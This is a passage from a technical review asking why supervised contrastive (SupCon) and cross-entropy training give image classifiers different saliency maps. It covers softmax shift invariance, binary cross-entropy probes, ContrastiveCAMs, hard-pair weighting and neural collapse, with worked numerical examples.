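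SupCon changes the positives in a similar way. All but one of an anchor's positives come from other photographs, so the network has to match a cow in a meadow with a cow on a beach. This helps less when pictures of a class often share a setting. It is a reason to expect SupCon to rely less on background than MoCo does, but Arrighi and colleagues trained no self-supervised network with which to test this.

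Well-chosen positives are not enough, though, since their triplet networks also took positives from the labels and still gave scattered maps on ImageNet-S50.

The argument about positives also doesn't explain why SupCon should give tighter maps than cross-entropy, because cross-entropy uses the same labels and a meadow that appears behind cows, horses and sheep is a poor clue under either loss. In the pictures Zhao and colleagues chose, the supervised network's maps were the ones on the object.

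## Could the classification layer, rather than the features, shape the map?

The classification layer could account for part of the difference between the two losses' saliency maps. A Grad-CAM map combines the backbone's features with the layer's weights, and cross-entropy leaves those weights partly undetermined, so two networks can make the same predictions and still have different maps. Arrighi and colleagues trained this layer together with the backbone in their cross-entropy networks, but on frozen features in their SupCon networks. Their Eigen-CAM results suggest that the features differ too. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference comes from the layer and how much from the features.

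### The same predictions with opposite maps

The freedom in the weights comes from softmax shift invariance, the fact that adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Let $a$ be a picture's averaged feature vector and $w_c$ the layer's weights for class $c$, so that the logit is $w_c\cdot a$ plus a bias, which we can ignore here. Now add one vector $v$ to the weights of every class:

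$$\frac{e^{(w_c+v)\cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j+v)\cdot a}}=\frac{e^{v\cdot a}\,e^{w_c\cdot a}}{e^{v\cdot a}\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot a}}=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot a}}=p_c$$

The factor $e^{v\cdot a}$ differs from picture to picture, but it always cancels. The new layer therefore has the same probabilities and the same cross-entropy loss on every picture. The maps do change, as Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show for networks that end in averaging and a linear layer:

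$$\sum_k (w_{c,k}+v_k)\,A^k=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A^k+\sum_k v_k\,A^k$$

The last sum adds the same pattern to every class's map. This pattern can brighten or darken any region where the affected channels are active. If it makes a region's values negative, the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes that region from the map.

In this example, an image shows a cat on the left and grass on the right, and the feature map has only two cells, left and right. The fur channel is 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and the grass channel is the reverse, so both average 2. The network has two classes, cat and dog. Layer B below is layer A with 2 subtracted from both classes' fur weights and 1 added to both classes' grass weights.

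| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's weights (fur, grass) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dog's weights (fur, grass) | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Logits (cat, dog) | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Probability of cat | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM map for cat (left, right) | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Layer A's map is entirely on the cat, and layer B's is entirely on the grass. But only the fur affects the probability, because each layer gives grass the same weight for cat as for dog. If we deleted the grass, the probability of cat would stay at 0.88 with either layer.

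Whether real networks end up with such a shared pattern depends on how training sets the weights. For a single image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c-t_c)\,a$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_c$ and the $t_c$ each sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients for all the classes sum to zero. Plain SGD therefore leaves the average class weight vector unchanged, and adding weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Adam-family optimisers rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the updates no longer cancel and the average can drift.

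### Probes trained with binary cross-entropy

Gairola and colleagues tested how much the classification layer matters by freezing a backbone and training two linear probes on it, one with ordinary cross-entropy and one with binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(s_y)-\sum_{c\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(s_c)\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

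Binary cross-entropy, unlike ordinary cross-entropy, changes when the same number is added to every logit. If a picture of a cat has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, its binary cross-entropy is 2.1 and its ordinary cross-entropy is 0.41. Adding 10 to each logit raises the binary cross-entropy to 21, because the dog and truck logits are now strongly positive, but leaves the ordinary cross-entropy at 0.41. Gairola and colleagues expected this penalty on positive logits for the wrong classes to push the probe towards class-specific features.

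The researchers made many of their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class's logit among the units of the layer below, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. They constructed the two equivalent classification layers whose LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid pointing game, so those layers can't show what training produces.

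The trained probes can shape the map. The table gives the average LRP scores for ResNet-50 backbones on mosaics of nine ImageNet pictures, where chance is 11%. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

| Training of the frozen backbone | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9% | 32% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo-v2 | 50% | 80% |
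| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy barely changed, going from 71.2% to 70.6% for DINO and from 75.5% to 75.6% for the supervised backbone. Better classification therefore does not explain the gain of 18 to 40 points from retraining one linear layer. When Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear probe with an ordinary network of two or three layers, ImageNet accuracy rose, but the grid scores, which measure localisation, often fell.

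They also tested B-cos networks, whose layers make it easier to trace a prediction back to the pixels. For these networks' built-in maps, binary cross-entropy raised the score from 43% to 80% with DINO and from 15% to 87% with a supervised backbone.

The gains for vision transformers were more uneven. With CGW1, a map method that traces a class score back through the attention layers, the grid score rose from 34% to 50% for a supervised transformer, from 31% to 43% for DINO and from 48% to 52% for MoCo-v3. With CausalX, which masks parts of the picture and records the effect, the same backbones gained only 0.7, 5.3 and 3.8 points. On ordinary pictures, no backbone gained more than 1.1 points over all box sizes in the share of the CGW1 map inside the object's bounding box. Binary cross-entropy seems to help much more with telling apart the pictures in a mosaic than with separating an object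 from its background, which is what matters for SupCon.

The transformer results for attention rollout are puzzling. Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and, as Gairola and colleagues describe it, does not use the probe. A frozen backbone should therefore give identical rollout maps with both probes, yet the grid scores rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points. The test pictures may explain the increase, since each network's mosaics used the pictures it classified most confidently, or the software may have added class information to the maps. Gains of a few points with the other methods deserve some caution for the same reason.

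The backbone and the probe both affect the quality of LRP maps. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the probe was trained matters more than how the backbone was. That fits the three self-supervised ResNets with cross-entropy probes, which all scored between 48% and 52%. It fits the rest of the table poorly, because the scores with binary cross-entropy probes range from 32% for the supervised backbone to 92% for DINO, a wider gap than any change of probe produced.

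The paper hypothesizes that shift invariance caused the gains, but this is also uncertain. It is possible because the researchers trained the probes with Adam and without weight decay, so nothing held the shared part of the weights near zero. But the two losses also treat pictures without a cow differently. On these pictures, the "cow" logit only has to be lower than the correct class's logit under cross-entropy, while under binary cross-entropy it has to be negative. That difference alone could remove positive evidence from the other pictures in a mosaic. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights in the cross-entropy probe would separate the two explanations, since it removes the shared part and leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper doesn't report this test.

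### Why Grad-CAM is different

The comparison of SupCon with cross-entropy relies mainly on Grad-CAM, which is the main exception to these gains. On ordinary ResNet-50 backbones trained without labels, binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve the Grad-CAM grid scores. It did raise the supervised backbone's score, from 16% to 42%.

Grad-CAM is sensitive to the loss used to train the probe. When Gairola and colleagues switched from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy, the average entropy of the maps changed by +1.13 for MoCo-v2, +1.61 for BYOL and −2.94 for DINO. If they used the natural logarithm, the maps became about 3 times as large for MoCo-v2 and 5 times as large for BYOL, and shrank to about a nineteenth of their size for DINO. The entropy gaps between SupCon and cross-entropy are much smaller, at 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on ImageNet-S50. Changing the probe can therefore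 make Grad-CAM maps more or less compact by a larger amount than the difference between SupCon and cross-entropy.

Oh and Noh also got mixed results in a similar experiment. They kept each network's softmax layer for the prediction, trained a second layer with binary cross-entropy on the same frozen features, and made the maps from the second layer. They counted a hit when a box drawn around the bright part of the map overlapped the true box by at least half. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the hit rate rose from 49% to 59% for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, but fell from 55% to 54% for ResNet-50 and from 46% to 45% for InceptionV3.

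With Class Activation Mapping, the hit rate rose from 61% to 63% for ResNet-50. Oh and Noh credit the new loss for this gain, but they also set negative channel weights to zero when making the new maps. Without that step, the ResNet-50 hit rate fell to 50%, below the original 61%. They don't report a hit rate for the original layer with its negative weights set to zero. The result also depends on how heavily the loss weights the one correct class against the 999 wrong ones. With equal weights, the Grad-CAM hit rate for VGG-16 was 12% instead of 59%.

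Their example maps also grew to cover more of the object, so a layer without shift invariance does not necessarily give tighter maps.

Arrighi and colleagues made a smaller change than either of these experiments did. They don't name the loss they used to train their probes, but it was presumably ordinary cross-entropy, so the final layers of both kinds of network probably have the same freedom. The training settings suggest how much of that freedom each layer used.

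On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy networks used SGD. If weight decay also applied to the classification layer, as it does by default, it would shrink the average weight vector to less than a millionth of its starting value by the end of training. These networks' wide saliency maps therefore probably contain almost no arbitrary shared pattern.

On ImageNet-S50, the cross-entropy networks used AdamW, which lets the average drift. By the same calculation, weight decay would remove only about 0.1% of it. The SupCon probes used SGD, which leaves the average at its small random starting value or shrinks it. A shared pattern could therefore widen or narrow the cross-entropy maps while hardly affecting the SupCon maps. Either effect is possible because nothing fixes the direction of the drift.

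### The evidence from Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM doesn't use the classification layer, yet the entropy of its maps is also lower under SupCon than under cross-entropy, by 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on ImageNet-S50. With Grad-CAM, the drops are 0.42 and 0.50. The SupCon features must therefore differ from the cross-entropy features in a way that makes the strongest pattern of activity more compact.

The fall for Eigen-CAM is 36% of the fall for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet-S50, but these ratios don't show how much of the Grad-CAM gap comes from the features and how much from the probe. Eigen-CAM maps only the strongest pattern in the features, while Grad-CAM can give a lot of weight to a weak one. Suppose two backbones both have a fur channel with values of 10 on the cat and 0 on the grass. A second channel has values of 0 on the cat and 1 on the grass in one backbone, and is 0 everywhere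 in the other. The same classification layer weights fur by 1 and the second channel by 10. Up to a constant factor, the Grad-CAM maps are (10, 10) and (10, 0), but Eigen-CAM gives (10, 0) for both, so it misses a difference that comes entirely from the features.

Eigen-CAM could also overstate how much the features contribute to the Grad-CAM gap. This would happen if SupCon made the strongest pattern more compact in channels that barely affect the class score.

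The final layer also influences the features during cross-entropy training, because the backbone's gradients pass through its weights. Eigen-CAM rules out the finished probe as the cause of the difference between its maps, but that difference may still partly come from how the cross-entropy networks learned their classification layer.

A more direct test would freeze each cross-entropy backbone and replace its classification layer with a new probe, trained exactly as for SupCon. The resulting change in the Grad-CAM maps would measure the effect of training the layer separately. Any remaining difference between the cross-entropy and SupCon maps would come from the backbones' features and the different probe weights that the same training produces on them.

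### Maps of the difference between classes

Another remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels whatever the two share. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, call the resulting maps ContrastiveCAMs. They start from HiResCAM, which multiplies each value in the feature map by its own gradient and adds up the channels. In a ResNet, a channel's gradient is the same in every cell, so the HiResCAM map $H_c$ is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Its cells add up to the logit of class $c$, apart from any bias.

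Setpal and Liu prove that one can add any grid of numbers $B$ to the maps of all the classes without changing the predicted probabilities. They define the ContrastiveCAM of class $c$ against class $d$ as $H_c-H_d$, and the added grid drops out:

$$(H_c+B)-(H_d+B)=H_c-H_d$$

This is their uniqueness result. In the cat-and-grass example, layer A gives $(4,0)$ for cat and $(2,0)$ for dog, while layer B gives $(0,2)$ and $(-2,2)$. Subtracting dog from cat gives $(2,0)$ with both layers, so all the evidence for cat over dog is on the cat.

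ContrastiveCAMs also determine the probability, which a single class's map does not. If $D_{c,d}$ is the sum of the cells in $H_c-H_d$, then

$$p_c=\frac{1}{\sum_d e^{-D_{c,d}}}$$

In the example, the cells add up to 2, and $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is the 0.88 that both layers predict.

The uniqueness result covers only patterns that all classes share. Two different backbones could give the same probabilities and still spread the evidence differently over the cells. However, if two linear probes on the same frozen backbone give the same probabilities for every possible feature vector, their weights can differ only by the same vector added to every class's weights, so their ContrastiveCAMs must be identical.

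With many classes, there are many differences to map. Setpal and Liu also define a summary that subtracts the average map of all $K$ classes:

$$H_c-\frac{1}{K}\sum_d H_d$$

This also removes the shared pattern, but it can hide evidence. If a region raises the cat score relative to dog but lowers it equally relative to fox, the two effects can cancel in the average although both affect the prediction.

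Removing the shared pattern does not remove the context from cross-entropy maps. Using the absolute values of the summary map, Setpal and Liu found that 32% of a standard cross-entropy ResNet-50's map fell on the context in ImageNet-BG, a set of pictures with replaced backgrounds. The share was 69% for Hard-ImageNet, a set of fifteen ImageNet classes chosen because context strongly influences their classification. Both figures come from ordinary cross-entropy networks, not ones trained with the loss that Setpal and Liu go on to build from these maps.

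Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, apply the same idea to Grad-CAM by taking the gradient of a class's lead over the other classes instead of its logit. The lead can be measured against the average of the other logits, the highest one, or a smooth combination that gives the highest the most weight. They compared each version with ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and four conventionally trained networks. Using the average barely changed the maps, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the highest other logit gave a mean squared difference of 0.086 on ResNet-50, or typically about 0.3 per pixel.

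The close match with the average suggests that these trained networks have little shared pattern to remove. The choice of rival class matters more, because a sofa can count as evidence for "cat" over the average class but probably not for "cat" over "dog".

Piland and colleagues also exploited the freedom in the maps by fine-tuning each network for one epoch to push its maps towards the edges of the picture. On ResNet-50, the mean squared difference between the maps before and after fine-tuning was 0.23 for ordinary Grad-CAM, but only 0.06 for maps of the class score's lead over the average.

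CASE, which Williamson and colleagues propose alongside their test of class-specificity, also compares classes but does not solve the problem of shift invariance. It averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. In the cat and dog example, layer A's gradients point in exactly the same direction, so nothing remains and the map is blank. With layer B, the remaining gradient gives fur and grass equal weight, so the map is equally bright on the cat and the grass. The two layers make identical predictions but produce different maps, so CASE can still depend on the arbitrary part of the weights. Completely blank maps seem to be rare, since Williamson and colleagues found no vanishing gradients among 4,774 maps.

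### Would the gap between SupCon and cross-entropy remain?

Apparently nobody has made ContrastiveCAMs or similar maps for SupCon networks. On CIFAR-10, subtracting the average class should barely change the cross-entropy maps before the ReLU, because weight decay has probably brought the average weight vector close to zero. The gap between the cross-entropy and SupCon maps would then shrink only if the subtraction widened the SupCon maps. The outcome on ImageNet-S50 is harder to predict because of the different optimisers.

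Subtracting only the closest rival class would be a harder test on both datasets. The cross-entropy maps may be wide because they include sky or grass that supports several classes about equally. If so, the subtraction would remove much of it, and the gap would narrow. But the SupCon maps could change more, because on ImageNet-S50 SupCon's maps for two different classes are more alike than cross-entropy's. Small maps tend to score higher on that similarity measure anyway, though.

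The test on the average class needs no new training if the thirty networks still exist. One would subtract the average weight vector from every class's weights in the final layer, remake the Grad-CAM maps, and recompute their entropy and the share of each map that falls on the object. Every prediction would stay the same, so any change in the gap between the two kinds of network would come from the part of the weights that cross-entropy leaves undetermined. To test the closest rival, one would subtract that class's weights instead. Negative values need to be handled the same way for both kinds of network, because keeping only the positive part and taking absolute values can give maps of very different sizes.

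## Why might the loss change which regions a network uses?

Nobody has shown why SupCon gives smaller saliency maps than cross-entropy. Neither loss inherently favors the object or the center of the frame, so any such preference must come from the training images, the random augmentations or the course of training. Three explanations are plausible: images of the same class share the object more reliably than the setting, SupCon's gradients give extra weight to difficult pairs of images, and SupCon may keep fewer features per class. Researchers have proved or measured parts of each, but the link to saliency maps is still conjecture.

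### Every region gets the same gradient

A ResNet averages its feature map over the grid, and both losses depend on the feature map only through that average. Let $A_{ij}$ be the feature vector in one cell of an $h$ by $w$ grid, and $a$ the average over all cells. By the chain rule,

$$a=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{1}{hw}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

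The right-hand side is the same vector for every cell. For the two losses, the gradient with respect to the average is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial a}=\sum_c (p_c-t_c)\,w_c,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}}}{\partial a}=J^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}}}{\partial z}$$

Here $w_c$ holds the classification layer's weights for class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the embedding $z$ with respect to $a$, so it covers the projection head and the scaling to length one. SupCon's gradient depends on the other pictures in the batch, but it is one vector for the whole picture. If it pushes fur features up and grass features down, it does so equally in the cells that show the cat and those that show the lawn.

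The cells begin to differ one step further back. Suppose the last layer multiplies its input $x_{ij}$ in each cell by a weight matrix $V$, so that $A_{ij}=Vx_{ij}$. The gradient for the weights is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial V}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input over the grid. A lawn that fills three quarters of the cells contributes more to this average than a cat in the remaining quarter, if their inputs are equally strong. In a real ResNet, the final ReLU also blocks the gradient for any channel that is inactive in a cell. Both effects depend on the content of the picture, and they work the same way under either loss. Shuffling the cells of the finished feature map would leave both losses unchanged, so neither can favour the centre.

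### Cues that same-class pictures share

Consider a task with two classes, cat and dog, and two cues. The object cue, such as the shape of the face, points to the right class in 95% of pictures. The context cue, such as a sofa or a lawn, does so in 80%. Within each class, the two cues make their errors independently. Two cat pictures agree on the object cue if it is right in both or wrong in both, which has a probability of $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. The same calculation gives the other entries:

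| Pair of pictures | Agree on object cue | Agree on context cue |
|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one photograph | almost always | almost always |
| Two photographs of the same class | 90.5% | 68% |
| Two photographs of different classes | 9.5% | 32% |

Both cues match the positives almost perfectly without labels, but the object cue identifies them better when labels are used. At Arrighi and colleagues' batch sizes, an anchor's own second copy is then only one of about 52 positives on CIFAR-10 and one of about 21 on ImageNet-S50.

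Cross-entropy also favours the more reliable cue, though. When cues err independently, the ideal cross-entropy classifier weights each one by its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.94,\qquad \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}=1.39$$

Context gets 32% of the total weight. It never changes the decision, because the classifier follows the object cue whenever the two disagree, so accuracy is 95% with or without it. Including context still lowers the average cross-entropy loss from 0.199 to 0.160, because the classifier becomes more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they conflict. Cross-entropy training can therefore favour a cue that doesn't improve accuracy.

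SupCon can do the same. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate per cue, and $q$ is the context's share of its squared length. The similarity of two pictures is then

$$z_i\cdot z_j=(1-q)\,s_{\text{object}}+q\,s_{\text{context}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the pictures agree on that cue and −1 if they don't. With one positive and one negative per anchor and a temperature of 0.5, the average loss is 0.272 if the embedding ignores context. It reaches its minimum of 0.224 when the context's share is about 28%. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy can then rescale the two coordinates to reach the ideal weights of 2.94 and 1.39. In this example, both kinds of training end with the same classifier. SupCon would produce a classifier that uses less context only if its backbone had lost some of the information about context.

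Several newer methods change the positives because ordinary same-class pairs still allow a network to use context. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, gives the most weight to positives that differ only in the misleading cue. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) clusters images by their embeddings, then takes positives from the anchor's class but a different cluster, and negatives from the anchor's cluster. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to put one object in front of several backgrounds, and treats the resulting images as positives. In the cat and dog example, 32% of same-class pairs have different contexts. If only those pairs counted as positives, context would not help the network match them.

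*Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) argues that SupCon itself can encourage shortcuts, because the random alterations can make different pictures of a class look alike. The evidence is indirect, since part of it is that SupCon has higher loss values than the paper's own loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The percentages in the cat and dog example follow from its assumptions, but it is conjecture that real photographs behave the same way. Real cues are rarely independent, and nobody seems to have estimated how reliable they are in the datasets Arrighi and colleagues used to compare the maps.

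### Extra weight on difficult pairs

Cross-entropy already puts more weight on difficult pictures. The gradient for each logit is $p_c-t_c$, so a cat picture with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck gives gradients of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Training therefore raises the cat logit and lowers the other two, dog more than truck. The gradients shrink towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right answer.

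SupCon distributes the weight over individual pictures instead of classes. Let $P_{ia}$ be picture $a$'s share of the denominator in the loss for anchor $i$, $P(i)$ the set of positives and $N(i)$ the set of negatives. Khosla and colleagues derive the gradient for the anchor as

$$\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_{p\in P(i)}\Big(P_{ip}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\Big)z_p+\sum_{n\in N(i)}P_{in}\,z_n\Big]$$

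The network scales each embedding to length one, so stretching the vector before this step has no effect. Only the part of $z_p$ at right angles to the anchor can move it, and that part has length

$$\sqrt{1-(z_i\cdot z_p)^2}$$

This factor is 0.14 for a positive that almost coincides with the anchor (a dot product of 0.99) and 1 for a positive at right angles to it. Khosla and colleagues use this factor to prove that hard positives and negatives contribute much more than easy ones, and that the effect depends on the normalisation.

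The earlier example of two cats and two dogs shows the combined effect. The anchor cat is at $(1,0)$, the other cat is at $(0.8,0.6)$, and the dogs are at $(0.6,-0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. At a temperature of 0.5, the other cat pulls the anchor upwards with a strength of 0.56, the nearer dog pushes it upwards with 0.57, and the farther dog pushes it downwards with 0.22. At a temperature of 0.1, these strengths are 0.72, 0.95 and 0.003, so the farther dog has almost no influence.

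*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) describes the same concentration on the nearest negatives in self-supervised training. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds that, with labels, a low temperature also makes the loss pull the anchor most strongly toward the positive least similar to it.

This could make a network rely less on context and more on the object. For an image of a cat on a lawn, the hardest negative may be a dog on a lawn and the hardest positive a cat on a sofa. Pushing the cat's embedding away from the dog's and pulling it toward the other cat's both make the lawn less important. In the two-cue example, 82% of the different-class pairs that share exactly one cue share the context, so negatives like the dog on a lawn are common.

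Which pairs are difficult depends on the cues the embedding already uses. If it relies mainly on the object, the most difficult negatives are dogs that look like cats, and context helps separate them from cats. In the two-cue example, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the context's best share from 28% to 46%. Extra weight on difficult pairs therefore tends to reduce reliance on whichever cue dominates, so it favours the object only if the network would otherwise rely too much on context.

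Experiments that didn't involve saliency maps suggest that the two losses train networks differently. In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), Graf, Hofer and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones and counted the steps a ResNet-18 needed to fit all the labels. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the share of random labels with cross-entropy, but faster with SupCon. Above a certain share, the network trained with SupCon never fitted all the labels within the allotted steps. They attribute the difference to how the losses handle a mislabelled picture: cross-entropy treats it separately, while SupCon has to match it with every other picture that has the same label.

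The loss might change the saliency maps by changing how much a network relies on incidental backgrounds, though this is conjecture. A cross-entropy network can learn an unusual cat picture by a detail found only in that picture, such as a red curtain. Under SupCon, the curtain doesn't help match the picture with other cats. SupCon might therefore reduce reliance on such backgrounds, but not on the grass that appears behind most cows.

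### Fewer features per class

SupCon maps could also be smaller because the network keeps fewer features for each class. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) study class collapse in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* When a class collapses, the network no longer distinguishes between kinds of picture within it, such as fluffy and short-haired dogs. The paper connects class collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions among the many that fit the training data.

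Their proofs concern a linear model with a class feature, a subclass feature and irrelevant features, such as the background. Every solution that minimises the supervised loss gives all training pictures of a class the same embedding. On new pictures, some of these solutions still distinguish the subclasses, but the one with the smallest weights does not. They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training.

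They then trained a ResNet-18 with SupCon on CIFAR-100, using only 20 broad labels, and tested how well a linear probe could recover the 100 original classes. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad labels never dropped. In their comparison of losses on the same dataset, SupCon reached 26.1% on the original classes. Predicting the broad label perfectly and guessing among its five classes would give 20%. Adding a self-supervised term with a fifth of the total weight raised SupCon's accuracy to 41.4%.

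The measurements show that SupCon networks can learn fine distinctions and later lose them. Xue and colleagues only conjecture that simplicity bias is the cause. Their proofs also use the spectral contrastive loss instead of SupCon. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe the spectral loss as rarely used in practice and work with one much closer to the standard SupCon loss. They prove that the best arrangement of the training embeddings lies between full collapse and an even spread of all pictures, depending on the weight of the self-supervised term.

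If a cross-entropy network recognises cats by their faces, fur and tails, and a SupCon network uses only their faces, the SupCon map will be smaller and more concentrated on the cat. But the SupCon network may fail when the face is hidden, so a smaller map does not show that the classifier is better. A SupCon network could also discard context that varies within a class, such as whether a cat is on a sofa or a lawn, but it may still use context that nearly all pictures of a class share, such as the sea behind ships.

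This explanation fits the ImageNet-S50 results, where the SupCon Grad-CAM maps seem to have shrunk within the object as well as losing context. It also fits the triplet networks. Although their training also concentrated on difficult negatives, their maps were larger than SupCon's, perhaps because triplet loss stops pulling images together once the margin is reached and so causes less collapse. The triplet networks' lower accuracy could also explain their larger maps on ImageNet-S50, but is unlikely to explain them on CIFAR-10.

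The collapse explanation fits the training lengths less well. If collapse sets in late in training, it should have affected the CIFAR-10 networks more, since they had about five times as many weight updates as the ImageNet-S50 networks. But the Grad-CAM maps shrank slightly less on CIFAR-10. However, the speed of collapse may differ between the two datasets and networks.

### Why the same optimum need not give the same maps

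The main objection to all three explanations is that cross-entropy and SupCon have the same ideal solution. Graf and colleagues prove this for balanced classes and an encoder powerful enough to place every training picture anywhere in the feature space. For cross-entropy, they also limit the length of the feature vectors. Under either loss, the minimum requires all pictures of a class to share one point, and the points of the $K$ classes to form a regular simplex. This is an arrangement in which every pair of classes is equally far apart, with

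$$\zeta_c\cdot\zeta_d=-\frac{1}{K-1}\qquad(c\neq d)$$

for class points $\zeta$ of length one. Three classes form an equilateral triangle around the origin, for example.

Networks trained with cross-entropy approach this arrangement if training continues long after they fit every label, a phenomenon called neural collapse. Earlier work had shown that cross-entropy and squared error have this kind of optimum, and *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for label smoothing and focal loss, two variants of cross-entropy. In its experiments, large networks trained for long enough performed almost identically on test pictures with all four losses. The experiments did not include SupCon, but *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) finds a matching optimal structure for a supervised loss derived from InfoNCE, the standard self-supervised contrastive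 loss.

Even if both losses have the same optimal features, their saliency maps could differ because real networks stop short of that optimum, and at different distances from it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the usual differences between losses to training that does not reach the optimum. Graf and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each loss, using the same optimiser, batch size, number of steps, crops and flips, and no projection head. The SupCon features lay closer to their class averages than the cross-entropy features did, and those averages were closer to the ideal arrangement. Because the training conditions were closely matched, unlike those in the comparison by Arrighi and colleagues, this is good evidence that the loss itself changes the features.

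In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in collapse on the same two datasets. They measured the spread of picture features within a class by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. Effective rank, like the area of a saliency map, is the exponential of an entropy.

| Measure (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
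|---|---|---|
| Directions of variation within a class | 22.5 / 96.4 | 4.5 / 7.5 |
| Distance between pictures of a class | 0.69 / 1.05 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| Directions separating the class averages (ideal: 9 / 99) | 8.6 / 57.1 | 9.0 / 66.7 |

One proposed explanation is that cross-entropy does not constrain the length of the feature vectors. If the correct class has the largest logit, doubling all the features turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0 and lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing the direction of any feature vector. SupCon embeddings always have length one, so training can lower the loss only by changing their directions.

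The architecture can also rule out the ideal simplex arrangement. A standard ResNet ends in a ReLU, so its features are never negative, and neither are the dot products between class averages. With ten classes, the simplex requires those dot products to be −0.11. Graf and colleagues think this is why their CIFAR-10 networks fell visibly short of the ideal separation.

Another answer is that the theorems describe training pictures, while Arrighi and colleagues made their saliency maps from pictures the networks had not trained on. Two networks can have equally collapsed features on the training set and still process new pictures differently, as Xue and colleagues prove for the linear model.

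Features can retain a lot of structure even when they appear to have collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs. The features formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but an automatic grouping method could separate the two original classes within each cluster. A linear probe trained on the recovered groups reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes. The original classes also appeared in the features earlier in training than the five merged labels did. The course of training can therefore affect the features in ways that the theorems do not describe.

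The most important gap for saliency maps is that the theorems don't involve the picture at all. They treat each averaged feature vector as a point that training can move freely, whether its value comes from the cat, the lawn or both. Many feature maps have the same average. Here are two possible fur channels for one picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

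Both average 3, so they give the same logit and the same loss. If the cat logit depends only on fur, the first gives a Grad-CAM map confined to the top row and the second gives a uniform map. With the classification weights fixed, neural collapse would determine the total of the map before the ReLU, but not how that total is spread over the cells. The spread depends on the earlier layers, which the theorems don't cover. So two networks could reach the shared optimum with different maps, and tighter clusters do not by themselves imply more concentrated maps.

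Arrighi and colleagues suggest neural collapse as a possible reason for SupCon's better map scores, but leave it to future work. The classification losses that Koromilas and colleagues tested could help check this. One of them, NONL, scales features and class weights to length one and compares each class's weights with the pictures in the batch. It reduced the variation within classes to 4.0 directions on CIFAR-10 and 11.4 on CIFAR-100, close to SupCon's figures, and needed no separate probe. If collapse makes the maps smaller, NONL networks should also have smaller maps than networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. If they don't, collapse is probably not the reason.

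## Can a loss pull maps onto the object, and does that make the network more reliable?

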